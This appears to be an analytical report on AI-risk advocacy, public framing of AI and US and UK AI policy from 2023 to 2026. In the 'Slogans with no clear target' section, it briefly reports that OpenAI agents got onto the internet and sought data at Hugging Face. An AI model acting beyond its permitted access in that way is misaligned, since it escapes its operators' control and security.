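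Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in the discussion that in PauseAI's position he would be frantic to cut ties and would probably change the name. Another commenter suggested that a donor could fund a settlement in which Elmore gave up the name and started a group with a more combative one. It would be simpler for the international group to change its own name, since that needs nobody else's consent. But the group would lose the recognition PauseAI has spent three years building, and some people thought the change would reward Elmore. Still, most people will never read a statement about the difference between the two organizations, and they would notice a different name.

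Open chat servers create a similar problem with people who belong to no organization. In an undated progress report, PauseAI counts more than 2,000 members on its Discord server and more than 100 volunteers, so roughly twenty people could post there for every volunteer. Discord calls everyone on a server a "member", so a reporter could accurately describe someone with no other tie to the group as a member of PauseAI's Discord, and many readers would take this to mean that he belonged to PauseAI.

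The group could let newcomers read the server but not post until a volunteer had spoken to them. This would probably prevent some embarrassment and help volunteers notice people in distress. It would also take up volunteers' time and put off shy people who might have become good organizers. An easier change would be to call the server a public forum everywhere it appears, which would at least make its relationship to the organization clearer.

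### Did e/acc make the investors look moderate?

Investors such as Marc Andreessen want light regulation of AI, and e/acc may have helped them as a radical flank. A venture capitalist asking for a single federal law might seem reasonable next to people who looked forward to machines succeeding humanity. Or the investors may already have had the money and connections they needed and simply adopted a label popular with engineers.

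If e/acc helped the lobby by making it look moderate in comparison, the lobby should have done better once officials had heard of the label, and probably best when the label was most prominent. But President Biden signed his order on AI on October 30, 2023, two weeks after Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. The lobby's position improved after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, when Verdon was already turning to hardware. Public arguments can take years to affect policy, but the change of president explains the timing more simply.

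If the investors merely borrowed the label, their ideas and political involvement should be older than e/acc, and at least some of them are. The New Atlantis traces the complaint about stagnation to a 2011 book by the economist Tyler Cowen. In 2019 Cowen and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, called for a new science of progress. Technology workers in San Francisco, with support from Garry Tan, had organized recall campaigns against local officials, and Peter Thiel was backing Senate candidates by 2022. None of this shows that Andreessen's firm already had good access to officials on AI. Lobbying disclosures and meeting records from before May 2022 would be better evidence of such access.

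The investors' language also fits the borrowing explanation better. To look moderate beside e/acc, they needed to keep some distance from it. Andreessen instead put the label in his profile, and his manifesto was as provocative as anything the founders wrote, so someone alarmed by e/acc had little reason to find him reassuring. His later super PAC has a generic name, and he may by then have wanted to look more moderate. But that would help only if officials noticed the difference, and no official is on record as saying they did.

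The choice of people is weaker evidence. Hashim and Irwin name Brockman and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs and a veteran of Bill Clinton's White House, as founders of Leading the Future. The Trump administration hired partners from Andreessen's firm. Experienced insiders would get these jobs if the investors had merely borrowed the e/acc label, but also if e/acc had made the investors look respectable, since radicals rarely receive the appointments that their more moderate allies do.

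If Santiago Cortés was right about why ordinary users adopted the label, the investors' fame probably helped e/acc as much as e/acc helped them.

There is equally little evidence that e/acc hurt the lobby. Grimes warned of a backlash in March 2023, the same month as the Future of Life Institute's open letter. But the letter asked for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI also released that month, so its signatories had reason to worry regardless of e/acc.

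The label may also have helped the investors by making engineers more confident about building AI quickly. The New Atlantis argued that e/acc mattered mainly as an answer to self-doubt within the technology industry. That would be recruitment, which doesn't depend on comparing radicals with moderates. The label had a limited effect on employees, at least at OpenAI, where the staff's anger counted against Leading the Future.

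## Which descriptions of AI spread beyond the people who began them

Anyone can repeat a description of AI without permission, just as anyone could put e/acc in a profile name. A warning that began with a few researchers can appear years later in a president's order, in support of a policy they oppose. Since 2023, the fear of extinction, complaints about visible harms and talk of a race with China have all spread far beyond the people who began them. So have the insults "doomer" and, less widely, "decel".

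### What helps a description travel

People more readily take up a description that fits what they already believe, which Benford and Snow call a resonant frame. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted in The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), thinks that what technology has done over the past 20 years has made many Americans doubt they will gain from AI. The claim that AI companies will enrich themselves at the public's expense therefore fits something these Americans already half believe.

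Who delivers a message can matter too. Research since the 1940s has found that voters take many of their opinions from people they know and respect, according to Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues' *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader, can reach conservatives who would ignore a safety researcher. The group she chairs, Humans First, began as an offshoot of the Center for AI Safety, but she told The New York Times that "the monster of social media" had drawn her in (*From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum*, 2026). A messenger's profession may matter less than their politics. In an online experiment by the economist Abel Brodeur and colleagues, negative messages about AI and the environment raised support for regulation, and it made little difference whether they came from a scientist or a journalist.

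Vagueness also helps a description spread, because listeners can supply their own meanings and still support the same speech. Safety researchers use "losing control" to mean that an AI system stops obeying its operators. In focus groups run by Trippenbach's team, white-collar workers who feared for their jobs also talked about losing control, but they meant control over their own lives, and some blamed rich people.

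Attaching AI to a political fight may make people less willing to act on it. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and counted their signatures on real Change.org petitions. People knew little about AI, expected it to hurt workers and wanted the government to act. But the paper's subtitle gives the main result as "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential".

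### Extinction and loss of control

In the 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky and a few others warned that a machine much smarter than people might kill everyone. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to more readers, and the open letter and the extinction statement of 2023 brought it to newspapers and governments.

Far more people accept the idea that AI could cause human extinction than think of it themselves. In Rethink Priorities' survey *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), people named what they thought were the three most likely causes of human extinction within a century. Only about 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and similar weapons. But when YouGov asked 1,770 Americans directly in October 2025, 53% said it was at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most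 Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The surveys differ in country and date, but they also asked different questions, and it is much easier to agree with a frightening suggestion than to come up with it. Among those in the American survey who had used chatbots, 85% found them helpful.

In September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising concern after a week of such warnings.

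Yudkowsky thinks the danger of AI is a reason not to build it. AI companies have adopted the warning without that remedy, and a company may conclude instead that careful people should build it first. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue in *Expert Comment* that since AI companies now warn of existential risks from their own technology, the public that pays for it should demand more than promises of economic growth.

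### Harms people can see

Complaints about visible harms had no single author. People took them up after particular events, often ones with a named victim. In an early case, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 after facial recognition software misidentified him. Waging Nonviolence credits activists who rallied around his case with forcing San Francisco and other cities to ban the technology. San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, before the arrest, so his story could have helped only campaigns elsewhere.

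Stories about chatbots and suicide spread further than warnings of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues tracked Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a very low level when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, and Britain's AI safety summit that November hardly affected them. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news of three deaths: in April 2023 (a Belgian man), October 2024 (14-year-old Sewell Setzer) and August 2025 (Adam Raine). After the news of Raine's death, searches for "AI regulation" also rose from almost nothing. Search figures are a crude measure of interest, but this pattern suggests that at least some people who heard about his death went on to look up regulation. That autumn California passed a law on companion chatbots, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed banning them for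 minors.

Opposition to data centers spread through neighbors and existing environmental organizations. By January 2026 these organizations were active enough on AI to be the subject of an academic study, *How are environmental non-governmental organizations setting the agenda on artificial intelligence governance?* (Low, 2026). Later that year, more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were organizing against data centers, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder. Most of these groups want to stop a data center from being built and have no position on how companies should test their models.

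### Testing the messages

Social Change Lab ran the most direct test of which harms make people act. In March 2026 it reported a preregistered trial with 3,467 British adults, meaning that the researchers published their plan before collecting data. The lab's funding proposal on Manifund had called for different groups to read about different harms, and for measuring both what people said they would do and whether they signed a petition or joined a campaign.

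The LessWrong post gives the results as an index of willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. Environmental harms did not persuade everybody, so the 100 must mark the top of the scale. The other scores show how each harm compared with environmental harms, not the percentage of people it persuaded.

Such an index can make a small difference look large. Suppose people who read nothing about AI rate their willingness to act at 3.00 out of 7, those who read about the environment at 3.50 and those who read about extinction at 3.07. If the index measures each gain as a share of the biggest one, extinction scores

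100 × (3.07 − 3.00) / (3.50 − 3.00) = 14

It would also score 14 if the averages were 3.00, 5.00 and 3.28. The choice of message would then matter a great deal, whereas in the first case no message has much effect and a campaigner loses little by choosing the wrong one. The post gives neither the averages nor the formula, so readers can use the scores to rank the messages but can learn little from them about the size of the gap.

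More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. That figure covers everyone in the survey, so it doesn't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often. The lab also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. But it assigned people a harm to read about, not an emotion to feel, so those who got angry may already have been more willing to act.

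Trippenbach and colleagues got a similar ranking in the United States by another method. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to interest the public in AI risk. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. The team weighted the answers to match the population by age, gender, region, education and 2024 vote.

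In this test, called maximum difference scaling, a message does well if people pick it as best more often than as worst. Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18). If people picked one as best 1,200 times and as worst 700 times, a simple score would be (1,200 − 700) / 3,500, or about +0.14. A score of zero means people picked the message as best and as worst equally often.

Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children, all three of which did about equally well. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second worst in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six themes. Wording could matter as well as theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that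 it lowered the average for its theme.

This method makes people choose, so they can't call everything important. But some message has to rank first even if none would get anyone to sign anything, and the study didn't require anyone to act. The team's own focus groups are also a reason to be cautious about the top-ranked message. People cared deeply about their jobs but seldom saw losing one to AI as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

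The two studies agree that extinction is a poor opening message for a general audience but disagree about what should replace it. Neither shows that hearing about extinction has no effect. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are probably too high, because people who have just read a warning may feel they ought to say it moved them. A better study, by Hoes and Gilardi, had 10,800 American and British participants. The LessWrong post reports that stories of existential risk raised their concern about catastrophe without lowering their concern about immediate harms.

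Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for extinction's weak showing: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They took these from research on other subjects and say nobody has tested them on AI. The first two would be hard to change, but the third might weaken as AI systems cause more incidents that people can picture.

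Both studies also came before the warnings of September 2026, when tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK. The LessWrong post contrasts the 300 people at PauseAI's London march that February with the 1,800 who signed a petition against one data center in Pennsylvania. But signing is much easier than marching, and by the autumn PauseAI would have come out ahead if only sign-ups were compared.

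Even the trend in public concern before then is uncertain. Trippenbach and colleagues report that the share of people worried about losing control of AI held steady at about 60%. According to the LessWrong post, which cites a Seismic survey in five countries, the share fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Differences in question wording could explain much of the gap between the two accounts, so neither is good evidence that the warnings had failed.

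### Are legislators a different audience?

A campaigner who wants to persuade fifty legislators doesn't need the message that best persuades the public. ControlAI, then a team of three, persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. It used the extinction argument, which came last in both message tests.

The extinction argument might work better on politicians than on voters because a legislator can hear a full briefing and question the expert. Governments also already plan for wars and pandemics that most voters seldom think about. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, adds that politicians are especially afraid of being blamed for a disaster that someone had warned them about. A private warning about extinction exposes them to that blame even if few of their voters have heard it.

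The British signatures show that the argument can win support from politicians, but not that it wins more than another argument would. ControlAI did not brief a comparison group of parliamentarians about jobs, and signing a statement is politically much less risky than voting against one's party. In a fair test, researchers would offer legislators' offices briefings, each on a randomly chosen subject, and record who accepted, who asked for a second meeting and who later submitted a question or an amendment.

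The technology founder's theory is that money tends to decide political fights that few people notice, while votes can decide the ones that many people follow. This suggests how the two kinds of message might work together. An extinction briefing might get a clause into a draft bill, but legislators might drop it when lobbyists object, unless voters care about something in the bill. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over chatbots and suicide will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also cover catastrophic risks. They concede that legislators might stop at age limits or parental controls; an age limit would do nothing about a dangerous model that only adults use.

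### The race with China

The idea of an AI race is older than the current AI lobby. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In March 2021 an American commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, warned that the United States was not ready to compete. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model in January 2025, Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

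By then the idea was official policy. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. That November, in the order launching its Genesis Mission for scientific research, it said America is "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI, as Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025) records. In June 2026 the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still promised that the United States would "dominate globally".

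Of the four descriptions, the AI race has had the most powerful people repeating it, and it fits a rivalry that American politicians of both parties already believed in. It is also vague about whether winning means having the best model, the most users, the largest share of the chip market or the strongest army, and these goals call for different policies. Investors use it to argue against state regulation. Anthropic, which wants more regulation, has used it to argue for stopping the sale of advanced chips to China. Someone who fears extinction could also use it to argue for a treaty, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits during their arms race.

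The frame's main strength may be that it changes the question. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026), Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental effects, and the philosopher Travis LaCroix quote a commentator who told the New York Times that the place to start was not "How do we limit A.I. risks?" but whether the world is safer with America or China in the lead. Someone who accepts that starting point will see any rule that slows American companies as a danger before hearing what the rule is for.

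But officials' frequent talk of an AI race doesn't prove that the frame changed their minds. An administration that already wanted fewer rules and closer ties with the technology industry would have found such talk useful anyway.

### "Doomer" and "decel"

"Doomer" began as a name for people who expected civilization to collapse, including members of online forums in the 2000s who expected the end of cheap oil. Around 2018 it also became the name of a cartoon of a hopeless young man. By 2023 accelerationists were using it for people who feared AI. "Decel" came from e/acc itself and is probably more insulting because it sounds like "incel".

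Only "doomer" has spread widely. It needs no explanation, while "decel" means little to anyone who hasn't heard of accelerationism. People in more influential positions also used it. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, declared in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan blamed "the doomers" after the attack on Sam Altman's home.

The word "doomer" is useful to people who use it as an insult because it is imprecise. It can cover Yudkowsky, who wants to stop development of the most advanced AI, a senator who wants companies to report accidents, and even Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which builds the technology. Amodei said in 2025 that being called a doomer made him angry. A moderate group benefits from a radical flank only if outsiders can tell the two apart, and using the same insult for both makes that harder.

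Calling someone a "doomer" shifts attention from evidence to temperament, since the word names a kind of person and makes that person's fears look like a symptom. Some people have responded by adopting the language. Researchers ask each other for their "p(doom)", their estimated probability of catastrophe, and one show is called Doom Debates. This may make the label less insulting, but it also makes the label easier to apply to everyone else in the field.

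Nobody appears to have tested whether the label changes opinions. An experiment could show people the same proposal for safety testing and attribute it at random to "AI researchers" or "AI doomers".

### How "superintelligence" changed its meaning

Bostrom used "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field, and his book was mostly about how such an intellect might escape human control. For some years the word implied that danger. OpenAI still used it partly as a warning in 2023, when it set up a team to work out how to control such systems.

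Meta then began using the word "superintelligence" to promote its work. In June 2025 it named a new division Meta Superintelligence Labs, and the next month Mark Zuckerberg offered the public "personal superintelligence". That October, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, warning the public about something Meta was already advertising.

President Trump went further on September 29, 2026, when he ordered the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as far as the law allows (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order followed a White House meeting with technology executives, who signed a separate accord that day. In October, Trump called "Super Intelligence" "the highly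 accepted new and more accurate term" and said that people who refused to use it would be "THE ENEMY!" (Talking Points Memo, *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

The order changed the word's meaning as well as its tone. Bostrom used it for something that did not yet exist. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) explains that, for now, "Super Intelligence" has the definition that federal law already gave to artificial intelligence. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. A program that recommends films would qualify, as would software that has been on sale for decades.

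Under the institute's definition, the proposed prohibition on superintelligence would forbid a future system that could outperform all humans at most mental work, but under the government's definition it would forbid spam filters. An opponent could therefore make the demand look absurd without misquoting it, and campaigners would have to explain which definition they meant before they could argue for the prohibition.

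The damage to legislation should be smaller, because a bill can define its own terms. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition to Congress. That deadline fell on November 28. A narrow definition could restore something like the old meaning. There is no good evidence that the White House chose the word to weaken the campaign against superintelligence. The president may simply have liked the sound of the word, which the companies had already made attractive.

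### Slogans with no clear target

The term "AI" has a similar problem. Luccioni and LaCroix argued in November 2026 that it does not refer to any one thing. People use it for a statistical method, a chatbot, an industry, a building full of computers or an imaginary future machine, and often switch between these meanings without noticing. Protesters' placards have shown killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use. Vandals in Montréal wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, a research institute whose founder, Yoshua Bengio, signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

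This confusion can help the companies. Luccioni and LaCroix cite Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said the world would use much more fossil fuel over the next few years. He still told people who want a sustainable future to "lean into AI". The programs most useful for climate research are mainly small and predictive, while the new data centers mostly serve large language models. Huang's advice sounds reasonable only if these two kinds of AI are the same thing. Talk of "rogue" AI can also hide who is responsible. After OpenAI's agents got onto the internet in July 2026 and looked for data at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, people discussed the agents' strange behaviour instead of the company's security.

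Luccioni and LaCroix also repeat the common complaints that warnings of extinction work as marketing and distract people from present harms. The experiment by Hoes and Gilardi is evidence against the claim about distraction, at least for individuals. Marketing also only partly explains the warnings. Anthropic warned of existential risks in a filing to investors, but American law requires a company selling shares to disclose serious risks. Altman and Amodei were calling for slower development just before they met Trump in September. That is an unusual way to market a product, though an established company might gain if its rivals also had to slow down.

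Their conclusion that laws on "AI" must fail goes too far. The word "vehicle" covers both bicycles and oil tankers, and legislators write separate rules for each. New York's law applies to large developers of advanced models and doesn't depend on what "AI" means in general. They are right that such criteria can go out of date, and they cite Biden's 2023 order, which set its reporting threshold at 10^26 computing operations.

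The vagueness is partly an advantage for a march, as it was for the superintelligence statement, because an illustrator, a parent and a safety researcher can all walk behind a banner that says "Stop AI". But the vagueness also makes it easier for a politician to do what Leicht feared and regulate whichever kind of "AI" takes the least effort.

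## Who gained policy influence from 2023 to 2026

Politicians can borrow a campaign's language without doing anything it wants. We can judge whether a group changed a decision by asking who put the subject on the agenda, whose wording went into the text, who changed the minds of people with a vote or a veto, and what would probably have happened without the group.

The last question is the hardest. Suppose a bill has a 60% chance of passing on its own and a campaign raises that to 80%. If the bill passes, the chance that it needed the campaign is

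(0.80 − 0.60) / 0.80 = 25%

assuming the campaign could only have helped. If the campaign instead raises the chance from 5% to 20%, the answer is 75%. Nobody knows these numbers for a real bill, but a win against the odds is clearly better evidence of influence than a win that everyone expected.

### Biden's order and Britain's institute

President Biden's order on AI of October 30, 2023 was the insiders' biggest American success. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required developers to tell the government when they trained a very large model and to share the results of their safety tests. People concerned about present harms also gained a lot. The summary in AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents,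 lists privacy, algorithmic discrimination and disruption to work as subjects of the order.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, probably did more than any group to put AI on the agenda. Biden's deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain had added to the president's concerns. The insiders' influence is easier to see in the text of Biden's October 2023 executive order. Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had played a large part in drafting it. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Some order was likely anyway, since the White House had already obtained voluntary promises from seven companies in July. The insiders probably made the most difference to the reporting rule for very large models.

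The order lasted less than fifteen months. The Republican platform of 2024 had promised to repeal it, and Donald Trump did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, he signed a replacement in which he directed his advisers to write a new plan for AI (Federal Register, 2025).

In 2023 the Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, as the insiders had wanted. The Trump administration kept it and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to EY, the center announced voluntary agreements on May 5, 2026, with several leading developers to examine their models before release.

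Britain's AI Safety Institute has a similar history. In 2023, Rishi Sunak's government created a task force on advanced AI, gave it £100 million and put it under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just published an essay about the race to build "God-like AI". The task force became the institute that November. Sunak had met the heads of the leading AI companies in May, and people who shared the safety researchers' concerns were advising him. Public pressure cannot explain these decisions, since PauseAI had barely started protesting in Britain.

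Labour kept the institute after Sunak's government ended and in February 2025 changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". The institute has no statutory power to make a company hand over a model, so a company could legally stop cooperating with it.

These cases partly support PauseAI's prediction that gains without a public campaign behind them are lost first. Biden's order was revoked quickly, but both institutes lasted without a campaign. An institute has staff who are useful to the next government, and its work can be presented as security or standards if "safety" falls out of favour. A reporting rule mainly imposes a duty on companies, which gives them a reason to want it repealed.

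### California and New York

In 2024 California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Sponsors in California usually help draft a bill, and those of SB 1047 included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and the youth group Encode.

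The sponsors therefore influenced the agenda and the text. Both houses passed the bill by wide margins after Wiener weakened it, partly in response to Anthropic. But Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. OpenAI, Meta, Google, Andreessen's firm and several Democratic members of Congress had opposed it. Newsom objected that it regulated models by size, whether or not people used them for anything risky. His reasons matched some of the opponents' arguments, though we can't tell whether the opponents persuaded him or he already agreed with them.

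The failed bill influenced its successor. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. In June 2025 they recommended transparency, protection for whistleblowers and the reporting of serious incidents. Wiener wrote these into SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state within fifteen days, or within a day if lives are in immediate danger. It dropped SB 1047's compulsory audits and special liability. Anthropic endorsed it, and other companies fought it much less than SB 1047. The safety groups got a law by giving up most of what the companies disliked. Without SB 1047 and its veto, there would probably have been no expert report, so the groups have a good claim to influence here.

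New York's RAISE Act took a similar path. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes got it through the legislature in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it close to California's SB 53 and cut the largest fines, and she signed it that December. Parts of it are still stricter than SB 53, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The legislators and their allies put the subject on the agenda, but companies and the governor had a lot of influence over the final text. California did too, because Hochul could copy a law that the companies were already preparing to obey.

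Neither state needed a mass movement to pass its law. The subject was technical, the sponsors had experts, and polls suggested that voters liked the idea. This is roughly the approach Leicht recommended, in which narrow groups ask for modest rules. But the laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing, so a company that published an alarming plan and followed it could comply with much of SB 53.

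### The Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, along with three executive orders. One restricted the government to buying language models that it considers ideologically neutral, another sped up data center construction, and the third promoted exports of American AI (Akin Gump, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*).

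Trump's plan included much of what investors and AI companies had asked for. It favoured models whose weights anyone can download, faster permits for data centers and fewer regulations, and it suggested steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI laws. But Trump would probably have adopted a similar plan without the lobby's submissions, though perhaps with fewer details that suited investors. He had campaigned against Biden's order, and many of his advisers came from the technology industry.

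The plan also recommended some measures that safety researchers wanted: research into how models work and how to control them, government testing for national security risks, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These were probably easier to accept because they didn't get in the way of building AI faster.

In January 2026 a House subcommittee questioned Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about putting parts of the plan into law. According to the House Science Committee's hearing charter, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the members wanted to inform future legislation, including a renewal of the National AI Initiative Act. The accelerationists' main goal, a federal law that overrides state AI laws, was proving much harder to achieve.

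### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote it so that states would risk losing some federal broadband money if they regulated AI. Two days before the final vote, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed with him on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for artists' voices and likenesses. She then changed her mind and proposed removing the moratorium, which the Senate voted to do on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.

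Fewer senators had been persuaded than the margin suggests. Even Cruz voted to remove the provision he had written. Once it was clearly going to lose, its supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. The outcome depended on Blackburn and the few other Republicans who might have joined her in a closer vote.

Many people had been pressing those senators. Steve Bannon opposed the moratorium from the right, and child safety groups, musicians and safety advocates opposed it too. Seventeen Republican governors and a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general also objected. The governors and attorneys general wanted to keep their own powers, and a Republican senator would have listened to them even without a movement.

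This was still an unlikely win, because the House had already passed the measure and Republican leaders wanted it. The coalition as a whole probably changed the result, but no single member can take the credit, because the moratorium might still have failed if any one of them had not taken part. The coalition's task was also easy in one respect, since its members only had to agree to stop a measure and did not have to write a law together.

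### The order against state laws and what followed

The vote removed the provision, but by November 2025 Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language again, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. When that effort also stalled, Trump acted without Congress.

President Trump signed his order on December 11, 2025. The official text in the Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begins by linking American leadership in AI to security and "dominance across many domains". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the order's two main tools. The attorney general had to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and states with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to certain funds left over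 from a federal broadband program.

The order was a gain for the investors' lobby, but it also reflects the vote in July. It directed officials to draft a federal law that would leave in place state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure and state government purchasing. The first two exceptions match the complaints of parents and of people who live near data centers. State rules on catastrophic risk got no exception, so people worried about visible harms had apparently won some protection that those warning of extinction had not.

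An executive order cannot cancel a state law, as Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, pointed out the week Trump signed his order to block state AI regulations. Many legislators acted as if they agreed. Six months later, states were regulating AI more and more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

Colorado was an exception. Its 2024 law required precautions against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. Before any court ruled, the state replaced the law with one based mainly on giving people notice, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but some weakening was likely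 anyway, because Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original law and legislators had already postponed it.

The administration kept trying to override state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a statement that laws like Colorado's are invalid where they conflict with a federal scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law.

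By the end of November there was still no federal statute. The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their June draft would have overridden some state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). As introduced, the bill would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the laws in California and New York. It would not affect general laws, protections for minors or rules for businesses that use AI.

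On November 19, Trahan proposed what she calls "floor preemption". Stronger state laws would stand, and the federal rules would replace only weaker ones or apply where a state had none. This would give the safety groups a national minimum but deny investors the single national rule they wanted. Someone would still have to decide which of two different laws is stronger. New York's shorter deadline is easy to compare with California's, but a law that requires audits would be much harder to rank against one that protects whistleblowers. Trahan's party had won the House sixteen days earlier, which probably explains the timing better than any campaign does.

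### Early access to new models

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It is three pages long, while Biden's AI order was 36. In it, Trump asks developers to let the government see advanced models for a month before they release them. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

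The shorter period is good evidence that industry influenced the text. EY reports that the administration shelved a draft after companies and White House officials said it might hold back innovation. The rest of the policy seems to have changed less in the final days. In *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, Pompilio (2026) describes the signed version as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22.

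AI progress probably put the subject on the agenda. Anthropic had judged its Mythos model too risky to release widely and was offering it only to selected organizations, including banks and large technology companies. It added 150 more organizations on the day Trump signed the order, according to Fortune (2026). Such a model gives even a government that dislikes regulation a reason to examine it before foreign hackers gain access.

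The order gave several groups part of what they wanted. Safety researchers had long asked for testing before release. Amy Kremer, Steve Bannon and their allies had wanted the government to approve AI models, but the order gave it only early access to the models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, which suggests it placed little burden on them.

### What the White House did in September and October 2026

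The White House took three steps that autumn. On September 29, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, telling agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The same day, he and six executives signed a safety accord. On October 4, he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with the industry.

The renaming order added no safety requirement and gave neither side a policy it had asked for. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* that the order applies to official communications and documents other than statutes, so existing laws keep the old wording.

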